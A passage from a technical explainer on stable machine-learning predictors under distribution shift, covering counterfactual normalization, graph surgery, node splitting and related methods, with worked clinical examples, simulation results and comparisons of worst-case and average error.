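Counterfactual normalization, which Subbaswamy and Saria introduced in 2018, changes a patient's features, whereas graph surgery leaves them as they are and changes the distribution that the analyst predicts from. To normalize blood pressure, for example, the analyst estimates how much a treatment has lowered it, adds that amount back, and predicts from the result. The adjusted value is counterfactual because it describes the same patient under different circumstances, here without the treatment.

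Schulam and Saria (2017), in *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models*, had already applied this idea to the outcome. They trained a model to predict how patients would fare without further treatment, assuming that the records include every common cause of treatment and outcome. To test it, they simulated patients treated under different policies, trained a model on each group, and compared the models' risk scores (from 0 to 1) on a single set of patients. Between two policies that met the assumptions, an ordinary model's scores changed by 0.083 on average and the counterfactual model's by 0.001. Under a third policy that broke the assumptions, the counterfactual model's scores changed by 0.128. Counterfactual normalization is meant for cases where some common causes are missing from the records.

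### Finding the vulnerable variables

A feature is vulnerable if it has an active path to T through an unstable part of the graph. In the 2018 method, the unstable parts are the hidden variables, plus inclusion in the dataset if the data are a biased selection of patients. The method is more cautious than a selection diagram because it treats every hidden common cause as a possible source of change, even when the analyst expects no change.

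The search starts with all the recorded features. It looks for unstable active paths that are one arrow long, then two, and so on, and drops any feature at the end of such a path. It checks shorter paths first because dropping a feature can open a longer path that the feature had blocked.

In the meningitis example, where smoking is hidden, the search drops chronic disease first, because the path

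chronic disease ← smoking → meningitis

has only two arrows. Treatment and blood pressure are both effects of chronic disease, so they now have unstable paths of three arrows, and the search drops them too. Only age is left.

One pass of this search can miss a vulnerable feature, although the paper presents a proof that it can't. Take the stroke graph, in which a drug affects strokes through blood pressure and frailty is hidden. Add another hidden variable, salt intake, that affects blood pressure and thirst. The search drops the drug at two arrows and blood pressure at three. Dropping blood pressure opens the path

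thirst ← salt intake → blood pressure → stroke

which also has three arrows, but the search has already moved on to four. Repeating the search until it drops nothing more solves this.

The stroke graph also shows a second gap in the search, which only examines paths that start at a feature. The search therefore never rejects the empty set, even though the overall stroke rate changes with prescribing. So an analyst should also check that no active path connects T to an S node, given the final set of features.

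### Splitting a node

Dropping a vulnerable feature also discards its stable links to the label. In the aspirin example, chest pain (C) is vulnerable because of the path C ← A ← K → T, but it is also a direct effect of cancer. Node-splitting separates the two:

1. Add a new node, C*, for the pain the patient would have had without aspirin.
2. Redirect every arrow into C so that it points to C* instead, except the arrow from aspirin.
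3. Add an arrow from C* to C.

The new graph is

K → T, K → A, T → C* → C ← A

The new version describes the same data as the old one. C* contains the effect of cancer and the random variation in pain, and C is C* plus the effect of aspirin.

The direct link T → C* stays active, while the unstable path from C* to T is now C* → C ← A ← K → T. That path is blocked at C unless the model conditions on C or something C causes, so the model must leave out the original C. A model given both C and C* could infer each patient's aspirin use from the difference between them, which would restore the unstable link.

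Splitting can't repair a path that leaves a feature through one of its effects. Suppose the data come from a hospital that admits people either because of chest pain or because another clinic has found a tumour:

C → inclusion ← T

After the split, the path C* → C → inclusion ← T stays active because it passes through C as a chain. Removing the effect of aspirin does not block this path, because pain itself brings patients into the data.

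An analyst can't subtract the effect of an unrecorded cause from a feature. If asbestos causes both cancer and chest pain but the records omit it, the path C ← asbestos → T is unstable. The new node C* inherits the arrow from asbestos, so it is just as vulnerable as C.

### The full procedure

Once the search has removed the vulnerable features, the analyst considers each of them again in reverse causal order, with effects before causes:

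- If the feature has no stable active path to T, leave it out.
- If it no longer has an unstable active path to T, put it back unchanged.
- If all its unstable active paths enter through recorded parents, split the node and keep the version without those parents' effects.
- Otherwise, leave it out.

The analyst then removes any feature that has no stable active path left and fits an ordinary model of T to the rest.

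The order matters because including a normalized feature can make its remaining causes informative. For example, if air pollution also causes chest pain, C* is a common effect of pollution and cancer, so the pollution level helps to interpret C*. The analyst therefore has to decide whether to include C* before deciding whether to include pollution.

In the meningitis example, the analyst considers blood pressure first. Its unstable paths run through treatment and chronic disease. The records include both, so the analyst uses the blood pressure the patient would have had without either. Treatment and chronic disease then have no stable path to meningitis, so the analyst leaves them out of the model. The final model uses age and normalized blood pressure.

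Subbaswamy and Saria also suggest that clinicians may find "blood pressure without treatment" easier to understand than the abstract features that some other methods construct, but they did not test this.

### What the subtraction assumes

The effect being removed must be additive, meaning it doesn't depend on the feature's other causes. The effect isn't additive in the earlier numerical version of the aspirin example, where aspirin lowers the probability of chest pain by 40 percentage points in patients with cancer and by 15 points in the others. The right correction therefore depends on whether the patient has cancer, which is what the analyst is trying to predict.

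Additive effects can be nonlinear. One of the 2018 simulations includes a treatment whose effect wears off exponentially, although Subbaswamy and colleagues later described the method as requiring linear mechanisms.

The parents whose effects the analyst removes must be recorded in both training and deployment, because the predictor needs their values for each new patient. Their effects must also be the same in both environments. Otherwise, an effect estimated at the source hospital would be the wrong amount to subtract elsewhere. The method can therefore handle changes in who takes aspirin, provided aspirin's effect stays the same. *Stable predictions for health related anticausal prediction tasks affected by selection biases* (2020), which uses a similar method, makes this assumption of constant effects explicit.

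### A linear aspirin example

Suppose that smoking, cancer, aspirin use and pain are all continuous quantities with an average of zero. T could be the size of a tumour, for instance, and A the dose of aspirin. They follow the equations

T = K + e₁

A = wK + e₂

C = T + A + e₃

where K and the three noise terms are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The number w describes how strongly smoking influences prescribing, and only w differs between hospitals. It is 2 at the source hospital. In these equations aspirin increases pain, which keeps the signs simple. If it reduced pain by the same amount, the analyst would add A instead of subtracting it, and all the errors below would be the same.

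The normalized feature is C − A = T + e₃. The variance of T is 2 and that of the noise is 1, so the best prediction of T is ⅔(C − A). Its mean squared error is

2 · 1 / (2 + 1) = 2/3

This doesn't involve w, so the error is the same at every hospital.

An ordinary regression of T on A and C at the source hospital gives the prediction (6C − 4A)/11. Substituting the equations for C, A and T gives its error at a hospital with any other w:

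T − (6C − 4A)/11 = [(5 − 2w)K + 5e₁ − 2e₂ − 6e₃] / 11

The mean squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients:

[(5 − 2w)² + 25 + 4 + 36] / 121 = (90 + 4w² − 20w) / 121

| w | Ordinary regression | Normalized predictor |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.207 | 0.667 |
| 0 | 0.744 | 0.667 |
| 2 (source) | 0.545 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 0.612 | 0.667 |
| 6 | 0.942 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 2.397 | 0.667 |

The ordinary regression is better for w between about 0.52 and 4.48, and worse elsewhere. Always predicting the average would give an error of 2, so the ordinary regression is worse than using no features when w is below about −4.2 or above about 9.2.

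In this example, graph surgery gives the same predictor as normalization. The surgery formula multiplies P(T), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, by P(C | T, A), a normal distribution with mean T + A and variance 1. The second factor depends on C and A only through C − A. Scaling the product to integrate to 1 over T gives a normal distribution for T with mean ⅔(C − A) and variance 2/3.

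The same argument holds for any noise distribution if the effect of aspirin is additive and the noise is independent of T and A. Surgery works even without additivity, as in the version with yes-or-no chest pain. The advantage of normalization in this graph is that the analyst needs only an ordinary one-feature model after the subtraction. In some other graphs, counterfactual features also keep information that surgery discards.

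### Estimating the effect to subtract

In practice, the analyst has to estimate the effect of aspirin from source data by regressing C on T and A. Smoking, the hidden variable K, doesn't bias this regression because it affects pain only through cancer and aspirin. In the linear example, the regression recovers the correct effect of 1.

This regression must include the label, even though the label is the variable to be predicted. Many researchers, including many in brain imaging, instead regress a feature on the unwanted variable alone and keep the residual. Chaibub Neto (2020) proved in *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment as an alternative to linear residualization* that, when the label causes the features, the covariance between feature and label is never stronger with this approach than with the counterfactual method. With one confounder, the residual's covariance with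 the label is 1 − r² times the covariance under the counterfactual method, where r is the correlation between the confounder and the label.

In the linear example, regressing C on A alone gives an effect of 1.4, because aspirin use is also a proxy for cancer. Subtracting 1.4A removes part of the useful signal and reduces the feature's covariance with T from 2 to 1.2. The error at the source hospital is then 1.345, about twice that of the normalized predictor. The error also varies between hospitals because the feature still contains −0.4A, and it reaches 2.31 at a hospital with w = 4.

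The analyst doesn't need a new patient's label to subtract the estimated effect of aspirin from the patient's pain score. This subtraction is as important in deployment as in training. In *Towards causality-aware predictions in static anticausal machine learning tasks* (Chaibub Neto, 2020), a model trained on adjusted features but given unadjusted ones in deployment was still unstable. In the linear example, multiplying the raw pain score by ⅔ gives an error of 2 at the source hospital, which is no better than predicting the average. At a hospital with w = −2, the error is 3.78. The errors would be the same if the analyst subtracted A but the deployment hospital used tablets twice as strong, because the subtraction would still leave T + A + e₃.

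Chaibub Neto also found that the adjusted predictor's error can still vary with the spread of the label. In the linear example, the error is V/9 + 4/9, where V is the variance of T. It stays at 2/3 only because V is 2 at every hospital.

A hidden common cause of aspirin use and pain would bias the estimate of aspirin's effect. Suppose arthritis, which the records omit, adds one unit to both for each unit of severity, and severity has variance 1. The regression on T and A then gives aspirin an effect of 1.25 instead of 1. Subtracting 1.25A leaves −0.25A in the feature, so prescribing habits influence the predictions again. The graphical procedure doesn't reveal this problem because it approves C* on the grounds that C* itself is stable. Surgery can't use chest pain in this graph either. Counterfactual normalization therefore tolerates hidden common causes of the label and the treatment, but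 not of the treatment and the feature.

Chaibub Neto describes a test for leftover influence when the confounder affects a feature that the label causes. If the adjustment worked, the predictions should be independent of the confounder among patients with the same label. In the linear example, ⅔(C − A) passes because it equals ⅔(T + e₃), and e₃ is independent of aspirin. In simulations where a linear adjustment was wrong for the data, the predictions often remained correlated with the confounder.

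Some related methods need less causal knowledge than counterfactual normalization, which requires the full graph. Chaibub Neto regresses each feature on the label and the confounders, then subtracts the confounders' estimated effect. The analyst has to know which variables are confounders, but not how the features affect one another. The method assumes that the effects are linear and that the data include all the relevant confounders. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models* (2020) applies the same kind of adjustment to features that a neural network has learned from images, and tests it on coloured images of handwritten digits.

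### Tests on simulated data

Subbaswamy and Saria first tested normalization on a linear version of the meningitis example. They trained at w = 2 and tested at 100 values of w between −3 and 7, with 30,000 patients at each. The normalized predictor's error stayed constant, as expected from the algebra. Anyone repeating the experiment can find the correct equation for the treatment in the main text; the supplement misprints it, making the treatment depend on itself instead of on smoking. The supplement to the 2019 graph surgery paper similarly omits smoking from the equation for aspirin.

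Their second simulation compared two hospitals. Smoking, meningitis and chronic disease had the same probabilities as smoking, cancer and aspirin in the earlier numerical example, including the reversal at the deployment hospital. Blood pressure depended on meningitis, chronic disease and the time since treatment. They trained logistic regressions on 1,600 source patients and tested them on 400 others from the source hospital and 1,000 from the deployment hospital:

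| Features | AUC, source | AUC, deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Normalized blood pressure | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.92 |

The normalized model's result follows from the simulation's equation for blood pressure. After the subtraction, patients with and without meningitis differ by 0.5 units on average, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. These values imply an AUC of 0.96 at any hospital, so the difference between 0.96 and 0.97 is probably due to chance.

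The comparison at the source hospital slightly overstates the benefit of normalization. The model with the original features had more information but still scored lower, probably because a logistic regression can't represent the exponential decay of the treatment effect. The normalized model used a separate equation with the right shape. Adding the original features to the normalized one raised the source AUC to 0.97, but the combined model's AUC fell five points in deployment because it used the unstable link again.

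The fall from 0.95 to 0.80 also has more than one cause, because the timing of treatment changed as well, according to the supplement. At the source hospital, the average time since treatment was about 5 hours for patients with chronic disease and 19 hours for the others. At the deployment hospital, it was about 15 hours for both groups.

Normalization also made the two groups of patients easier to tell apart in the training data. Fisher's discriminant ratio measures this separation as the squared difference between the group averages divided by the sum of the group variances. It was 0.66 for the best original feature and 3.13 for normalized blood pressure. Removing the effects of other causes reduces the variation within each group, so it can be worth doing even for causes that are not on an unstable path.

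These results depend on good estimates of the counterfactual values. Subbaswamy and Saria measured how much by adding random noise to the true values, with standard deviations from 0.05 to 1, and repeating each test 50 times. With little noise, the normalized model did better in deployment than a model that also used the original features, but with a lot of noise it did worse, because the noise hid the effect of meningitis on blood pressure.

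Based on the simulation's equation, the normalized model would lose its advantage with added noise of roughly 0.37, nearly twice the natural variation in blood pressure. Its AUC would then fall to 0.80, the same as the ordinary model's in deployment. With noise of 1, it would be about 0.64. Random noise of this kind only makes the predictor less accurate, while a wrong estimate of the treatment effect can also make it unstable.

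### A test on sepsis records

For the remaining experiment, Subbaswamy and Saria used their artificially biased sepsis records. Of the 27,633 patients in the original data, 388 had sepsis that affected their blood. The feature to normalize was the international normalized ratio (INR), which measures how slowly blood clots. Both sepsis and drugs such as anticoagulants raise it.

They estimated the effects of sepsis, five kinds of treatment, seven chronic conditions and age on INR, then subtracted all but the effect of sepsis. Only the treatments were on an unstable path, so subtracting the effects of the chronic conditions and age just reduced variation. The final model used normalized INR, the chronic conditions and age.

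In principle, the selection bias didn't distort the estimated treatment effects, because selection depended only on treatment and sepsis, and the regression included both. If the regression had left out sepsis, the estimates could have been biased.

Averaged over 100 repetitions, the results were:

| Features | AUC, biased data | AUC, unbiased data | Precision-recall area, biased data | Precision-recall area, unbiased data |
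|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Normalized | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Normalized, plus original INR and treatments | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.24 |

The normalized model performed worse than the original model on data with the same bias as the training data and better on data without it. Its AUC stayed at 0.96, and its precision-recall area fell much less than the original's.

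Adding normalized INR to a model that already had the original features made no visible difference. The spurious association between treatment and sepsis was so predictive in the training data that the model apparently did not use the new feature. Normalization therefore helps only if the analyst also removes the vulnerable features.

The experiment is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Because there were so few cases of sepsis, Subbaswamy and Saria used strong priors for the effects on INR. They centred the priors on +1 for effects they expected to raise INR and on −1 for effects they expected to lower it, with little room for the data to change these values. The subtraction therefore relied heavily on expert judgement. They also designed the selection bias to match their causal graph, so the experiment didn't test what happens when real hospitals differ in ways that the graph leaves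 out.

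## Keeping more information by assuming more about the mechanisms

Conditioning, graph surgery and counterfactual normalization differ in how much of the causal graph they discard to remove an unstable dependence. In 2022, Subbaswamy and colleagues arranged stable predictors in a hierarchy, from conditional to interventional to counterfactual distributions. Higher levels can keep more information but need stronger assumptions.

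### Disabling one arrow or all of them

A selection diagram marks variables as mutable, while the hierarchy marks individual arrows as unstable. If a variable's whole mechanism may change, every arrow into it is unstable. An analyst who knows that only one cause's direct effect varies can mark just the arrow from that cause.

The paper's main example has a label T and three features:

V → T, T → X, T ↔ X, X → Z, T → Z

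Only T → X is unstable. The example is abstract, but T could be the severity of a lung infection, with V as age, X as inhaler use and Z as heart rate. Some hospitals prescribe inhalers for infections and others don't. Asthma, which the records omit, worsens infections and leads to inhaler use at every hospital. Infections and inhalers both raise the heart rate.

A stable conditional predictor can use only age, P(T | V). Inhaler use is a common effect of infection and hospital policy, and heart rate is a descendant of inhaler use, so conditioning on either one makes the prediction depend on the policy.

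Surgery deletes both arrows into X and gives

P(T | V, Z, do(X)) ∝ P(T | V) · P(Z | X, T)

This recovers the information in heart rate, but inhaler use no longer serves as a clue to asthma, although that link is stable.

A counterfactual can disable just the edge T → X by replacing X with X(T=0), the patient's inhaler use if there had been no infection. This value still reflects asthma.

A linear version shows what each level is worth. Let H be the severity of asthma, and let V, H and the noise terms be independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1:

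T = V + H + e₁

X = λT + H + e₂

Z = T + X + e₃

Only λ differs between hospitals. Predicting from age alone leaves H + e₁ unexplained, which has variance 2. The surgery predictor also uses Z − X = T + e₃, which measures T with noise of variance 1. The counterfactual predictor uses both of these and X(T=0) = H + e₂, which lowers the variance left by age from 2 to 1.5.

| Distribution | Mean squared error |
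|---|---|
| Conditional, P(T given V) | 2 |
| Interventional, P(T given V, Z, do(X)) | 2 · 1 / (2 + 1) = 0.667 |
| Counterfactual, also using X(T=0) | 1.5 · 1 / (1.5 + 1) = 0.6 |

### A counterfactual that requires the label

The distribution in the last row of the table is stable, but in practice nobody can evaluate it for a new patient. In the linear version, X(T=0) = X − λT, so computing X(T=0) requires T, which the analyst is trying to predict, and the new hospital's λ, which is the quantity that changes.

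The analyst can't detect this problem from the source data. The labels there are known, and age affects inhaler use only through infection, so the analyst can estimate λ by dividing the covariance of V and X by the covariance of V and T. The analyst could therefore fit the counterfactual model without being able to use it.

Averaging over the possible values of T doesn't help either, because with the source hospital's λ it gives the ordinary conditional P(T | V, X, Z). If λ is 1 at the source hospital, this predictor's error is 0.333 there but 2.11 at a hospital where λ is −1, which is worse than using age alone.

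Additive normalization avoids the problem because it subtracts only the effects of recorded causes, and only if those effects are stable. Here it can compute Z − X, and predicting from Z − X and age gives an error of 0.667, the same as surgery. Before choosing a counterfactual feature, an analyst should write out its formula and check that every term will be available at deployment.

The paper also describes counterfactual distributions that replace an unstable mechanism with another instead of disabling an arrow. They are meant to reduce the worst-case error. An analyst can fit them by reweighting and apply them without the label.

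If the new hospital can supply unlabeled records, the analyst can estimate its λ from the slope of inhaler use on age and then calculate the correct conditional for that hospital. If λ is 2, for example, the error would be 0.176. However, this method is reactive and needs a new calculation for each hospital.

### What each level requires

Every stable conditional distribution is also an interventional one, and every stable interventional distribution can be written as a counterfactual one, because setting a variable is the same as changing its value along all its outgoing arrows at once. So if no counterfactual distribution is stable, no interventional or conditional distribution is stable either. But a stable counterfactual distribution may not be usable for prediction, as the inhaler example shows.

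| Kind | What it discards | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | Whole regions of the graph | A stable set of features; source data are always enough to fit it |
| Interventional | Every arrow into the variables set | An identifiable query |
| Counterfactual | Chosen arrows only | An identifiable query, usually assumptions about the form of the mechanisms, and the values of the causes removed |

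Experiments can in principle test any interventional claim, but not every counterfactual claim, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment.

An analyst should therefore move up a level only when the lower one loses too much. The third level is worth its assumptions in cases like the following. Smokers (K) are more likely to get lung cancer and to take a blood pressure drug (A) that can cause coughing (C). Asbestos (B) also causes both cancer and coughing. The records omit smoking and asbestos, and the tumour (T) is still too small to cause symptoms:

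T = K + 2B + e₁

A = wK + e₂

C = A + 2B + e₃

All the terms on the right except A are independent with variance 1, and only w varies. Hidden confounders connect all three variables and A affects C, so P(T, C | do(A)) is not identifiable and surgery can't use coughing (C). It can only predict the average, with an error of 6. If the drug's effect on coughing is additive, C − A = 2B + e₃ is a stable feature, and predicting 0.8(C − A) lowers the error to 2.8.

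The analyst should estimate the drug's effect here by regressing coughing on the drug alone. Including the label, which was essential in the aspirin example, would open the path A ← K → T ← B → C and bias the estimate. The 2018 normalization procedure would reject this feature because it treats every hidden common cause as unstable. The analyst needs a reason to believe that the effects of asbestos are the same everywhere.

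### When the data determine a counterfactual

Without assumptions such as additivity, the analyst has to check whether the data determine the counterfactual distribution. *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (Correa, Lee and Bareinboim, 2021) gives an example in which exercise (X) affects heart disease (T) both directly and through cholesterol (M). To isolate the direct effect, the analyst changes exercise from x to x′ but keeps cholesterol at the value it would have had under x. The result, T(x′, M(x)), is called a nested counterfactual because one hypothetical value, M(x), is an input to another.

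They proved that any nested counterfactual can be rewritten without the nesting. In this case,

P(T(x′, M(x)) = t) = Σ_m P(T(x′, m) = t, M(x) = m)

The right-hand side still combines two situations, disease under x′ and cholesterol under x. If there are no hidden confounders, the two events are independent and the sum becomes

Σ_m P(t | x′, m) · P(m | x),

which ordinary records are enough to estimate. A hidden common cause of cholesterol and heart disease would make it unidentifiable from those records. Correa and colleagues also give a complete algorithm for variables with finitely many values. It accepts any mix of observational and experimental data, and if it fails, the counterfactual is not identifiable from that mix.

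Identification can fail even when there are no hidden variables. Suppose exercise affects weight, and weight affects heart disease both directly and through cholesterol. To isolate the path exercise → weight → disease, a person's weight would have to affect disease directly as if they exercised, but affect cholesterol as if they didn't. No dataset contains both values of weight for the same person. Weight is called a recanting witness in this case. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) cites a theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl that, without hidden variables, the effect along a chosen set of paths is identifiable exactly when there is no recanting witness.

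Hidden confounders can create a similar conflict within a group of variables, which is then called a recanting district. *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects* (2019) traces failures to identify path-specific effects for people with given features to a recanting district or a hedge. Linearity removes the conflict because the effect along a path is then the product of its coefficients. Hidden confounders may still prevent the analyst from estimating those coefficients.

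### Searching for a stable counterfactual predictor

In 2022, Subbaswamy and colleagues listed a complete search for stable counterfactual distributions as an open problem.

*Counterfactual Transportability* (Correa, Lee and Bareinboim, 2022) supplies part of the answer with a complete algorithm for deciding whether a particular counterfactual can be computed for one environment from data collected in others. The Python package y0 includes code for it. But the analyst has to choose the counterfactual first, so the algorithm doesn't find the best predictor or show that no predictor exists. A search that solved the open problem as stated could also return distributions that require the new patient's label, like the one in the inhaler example. It would have to exclude these to be useful for prediction.

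### Correcting features for fairness

Research on fairness uses the same operation because an arrow may be morally unacceptable even if it is stable. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) discuss admissions at Berkeley, where women were rejected more often than men because they more often applied to departments with low admission rates. They treat the effect of gender through choice of department as fair, so a fair predictor should keep that effect and remove only the effects of gender along unfair paths.

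Their method estimates each person's noise terms, then recomputes the features with the sensitive attribute set to a baseline value along the unfair arrows only. Suppose belonging to a group unfairly lowers a test score by 5 points, and each point raises a later rating by 0.4. The method adds 5 to each group member's score and 2 to their rating. If group membership also has a direct effect on the rating that the user considers fair, the method keeps that effect.

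This correction is possible because the sensitive attribute is recorded, unlike the label in the inhaler example. It still depends on the model being accurate. If the model leaves out a nonlinear effect of the attribute, that effect ends up in the estimated noise and therefore remains in the "corrected" feature. Chiappa and Gillam therefore add a hidden variable to the model and penalise dependence between that variable and the attribute during training.

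### Imposing invariance with a training penalty

For text and images, analysts can rarely write down the equations needed to make a correction. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, instead train a predictor whose output should stay the same if an irrelevant factor had been different. For example, the rating predicted from a film review shouldn't depend on an actor's name.

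Training data don't contain both versions of a review, so the method enforces a statistical consequence of invariance. If the label causes the features, an invariant prediction must be independent of the irrelevant factor among examples with the same label. If the features cause the label and a hidden confounder links the label to the factor, the prediction must be independent of the factor across all examples. A penalty measures how far the predictions depart from whichever condition applies. The method needs a record of the irrelevant factor, or a proxy for it, during training but not deployment, and it needs only one training environment.

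The choice of condition affects how sensitive predictions are to irrelevant changes. In one test, Veitch and colleagues altered the words "the" and "a" in product reviews to carry an irrelevant signal. The label caused the text, so the first condition was correct. Reversing the signal changed 1.4% of predicted labels with the correct penalty and at least 2.8% with the other. In a second test, models predicted whether a product was clothing, and the wrong penalty made predictions more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives. With the correct penalty, models were more accurate when the link between sentiment and the label changed, and somewhat less accurate when it didn't.

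But satisfying the independence condition doesn't establish invariance. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, show this with two binary variables. Suppose half of the predictions are positive whatever the value of the irrelevant factor. The data would be the same whether changing the factor altered nobody's prediction or reversed everybody's.

They also proved that, in almost all models with discrete variables, an invariant predictor can use only features that the irrelevant factor does not affect. In the yes-or-no aspirin example, a predictor that is counterfactually invariant to aspirin must therefore ignore chest pain and give everyone the same risk. The surgery predictor is stable but not invariant, since its estimate for a patient with chest pain depends on whether the patient takes aspirin. Invariance is stricter than stability, and it is unnecessary if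 only prescribing habits change. In the linear aspirin example, C − A is both invariant and informative, because aspirin's effect is additive and subtracting A removes it exactly.

Some fairness methods avoid discarding features by using both the actual person and a counterfactual version with a different value of the sensitive attribute. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes one that averages the predictions for the two versions, weighted by the probability of each value of the attribute. The average is the same whichever version is real, but the method needs a model that can generate the counterfactual version.

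### Control functions

With other assumptions about the form of the mechanisms, one can build a stable predictor without computing counterfactual features. *Boosted Control Functions* (Gnecco, Peters and colleagues, 2023) considers features that cause the label and share a hidden confounder with it. It assumes that a variable recorded in training, such as location, shifts the averages of the features and is independent of the hidden noise.

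A version of one of their examples has location G, two features and independent noise terms N₁ and N₂ with variance 1:

X₁ = G + N₁, X₂ = G + N₂, T = X₁ + N₁

N₁ is the hidden confounder, since it affects both X₁ and T. No subset of the features gives a stable conditional distribution when G shifts, and P(T | do(X₁)) is not identifiable without further assumptions. Their approach has three steps:

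1. Regress the features on G and keep the residuals, here N₁ and N₂.
2. Model the label as a function of the features plus a function of the residuals, called the control function.
3. Keep the function of the features, and add whatever part of the control function can be predicted from combinations of features that G doesn't affect.

In the example, G cancels out of X₁ − X₂ = N₁ − N₂, and the best prediction of N₁ from this difference is half of it. The predictor is therefore

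X₁ + (X₁ − X₂)/2 = 1.5X₁ − 0.5X₂

Its error is 0.5 however G shifts, compared with 1 for predicting T from its causal effect X₁ alone. An ordinary regression fitted where G has variance 1 has an error of 0.333 there, but 1.22 where G equals 3.

The second step doesn't have a unique answer, because X₁ + N₁ also equals 2X₁ − X₂ + N₂. Both ways of splitting the label lead to the same final predictor, so the analyst doesn't have to know the true causal effect. The method needs additive noise, a known form for the effect of G on the features, and either training data that cover the deployment conditions or a model that extrapolates correctly. Gnecco and colleagues tested it on California house prices, with latitude and longitude as G. Their predictor did better than standard methods under shifts absent from the training data and about as well otherwise.

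### Invariant matching when the label's mechanism changes

Control functions don't cover arbitrary changes in how the label responds to its causes. Du and Xiang (2022), in *Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response*, address such changes in linear models. In their example, a differs between environments:

T = aX₁ + X₂ + e₁

X₃ = T + X₁ + e₂

X₁, X₂ and the noise terms are independent with variance 1. The best prediction of T is

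½(a − 1)X₁ + ½X₂ + ½X₃,

which an analyst can't use directly without knowing the new value of a. But a also affects X₃, and the best prediction of X₃ from the other two features is M = (1 + a)X₁ + X₂. Substituting M into the formula removes a:

½M − X₁ + ½X₃

These coefficients are the same everywhere. At a new hospital, the analyst regresses X₃ on X₁ and X₂, which requires no labels, and inserts the result. The error is 0.5 for every value of a, whereas an ordinary regression trained where a = 1 has an error of 1.5 where a = 3. Surgery, setting the label, predicts X₃ − X₁ with an error of 1 everywhere.

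Matching needs unlabelled records from the new hospital, though, whereas surgery needs no data from it. Matching also needs several training environments, because within a single one M is a fixed combination of X₁ and X₂, and the data can't determine how much weight M should get. The label must have at least one recorded effect, and the method works only for some choices of the feature to predict. In this example, X₂ and X₃ work but X₁ does not. If the variance of the label's noise also changes, this formula fails, although a similar one still holds for predicting the label from X₁ and X₂ alone. The advantage of matching is that the analyst doesn't have to know the causal graph.

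## How much accuracy is given up

A stable predictor leaves out information that is useful at the source hospital, so its error there is normally higher than an ordinary predictor's. How much this matters depends on whether the user cares about the error at the source hospital, the highest error in any environment the selection diagram allows, or the average error over the places where people will use the predictor. The predictor with the lowest error on one of these measures can have the highest on another.

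### Source, worst-case and average error in the aspirin example

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a patient with cancer and 0 for a patient without. Lower scores are better, and predicting 50% for everyone always scores 0.25. In the numerical aspirin example, the scores are:

| Predictor | Source | Deployment | Worst case |
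|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditional, fitted at the source | 0.150 | 0.289 | 0.306 |
| Graph surgery | 0.187 | 0.163 | 0.194 |
| Overall cancer rate for everyone | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.240 |

The worst case is the highest score that any prescribing habits could produce. For the ordinary predictor, it occurs at a hospital where every non-smoker takes aspirin and no smoker does.

Surgery's Brier score is 0.037 worse than the ordinary predictor's at the source hospital but 0.126 better at the deployment hospital, where the ordinary predictor does worse than giving everyone the overall cancer rate. Log loss follows the same pattern, rising from 0.45 at the source hospital to 0.83 at the deployment hospital for the ordinary predictor and falling from 0.54 to 0.52 for surgery. A model fitted to the deployment hospital's own labelled records would have a Brier score of 0.131, so surgery is still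 some way from the best possible result there.

The surgery predictor is the same function at every hospital, but its error is not the same. Its expected squared error is 0.307 for cancer patients on aspirin and 0.206 for cancer patients not on aspirin. For patients without cancer, the figures are 0.119 with aspirin and 0.122 without. These four numbers never change, but the share of patients in each group does. At the source hospital the score is

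0.32 · 0.307 + 0.08 · 0.206 + 0.18 · 0.119 + 0.42 · 0.122 = 0.187

Across all possible prescribing habits, the score ranges from 0.156 when nobody takes aspirin to 0.194 when everybody does. Aspirin hides the pain of most cancer patients, which makes their cancer harder to detect.

The average error depends on how common each kind of hospital is. If every hospital prescribed like one of the two in the example, the ordinary predictor would have the lower average error only when more than about 77% of them prescribed like the source hospital. Similarly, in the linear version of the example, ordinary regression was more accurate for moderate changes in prescribing but much less accurate for large ones.

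### When surgery has the lowest worst-case error

A predictor is minimax if no other predictor has a lower worst-case error. A simple way to prove this is to find the environment where the predictor does worst and show that no other predictor could do better there. Every other predictor then has at least that much error in that environment, so its worst-case error is at least as high.

Surgery passes this check in the aspirin example. It does worst at a hospital where everyone takes aspirin. Aspirin use there gives no information about smoking, so the surgery estimate is the true risk given the recorded features, and no predictor can do better than 0.194. Surgery is also minimax in the linear version, because its error is 2/3 at every hospital and no predictor does better at a hospital where smoking does not influence prescribing.

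In 2019, Subbaswamy and colleagues gave two general conditions under which surgery is minimax for squared error. Both apply to the predictor that sets the mutable variables and observes all other features, provided it is identifiable. The first is that the predictor equals an ordinary conditional distribution P(T | W) for some set of features W. The second is that its formula does not depend on the values of the mutable variables, as in the front-door graph. The aspirin predictor meets neither condition because it takes each patient's aspirin use as an input, so its minimax property depends on the numbers in the example.

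Another theorem in the same paper states that surgery is optimal among predictors that can be used across environments without adjustment. The proof relies on the search returning the best candidate. The search compares candidates by their loss on source data, so the theorem doesn't establish that the chosen candidate has the lowest worst-case error.

Subbaswamy and colleagues showed in 2022 that surgery is not always minimax. They considered classification with one mutable variable and a bounded measure of error, such as the Brier score. In this setting, the minimax predictor is the best predictor for the hardest environment that the graph allows, meaning the one where the lowest achievable error is highest. Surgery is the best predictor for an environment in which the mutable variable is independent of its causes, and this need not be the hardest one.

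Their counterexample has three yes-or-no variables. The label T is 1 with probability 1/2. It influences a mutable feature W, and both influence a second feature Z:

T → W, T → Z, W → Z

Z is 1 with probability 1/2 if W equals T, and always 1 otherwise. The published version misprints the condition as "Y = X", where Y is the label and X should be W.

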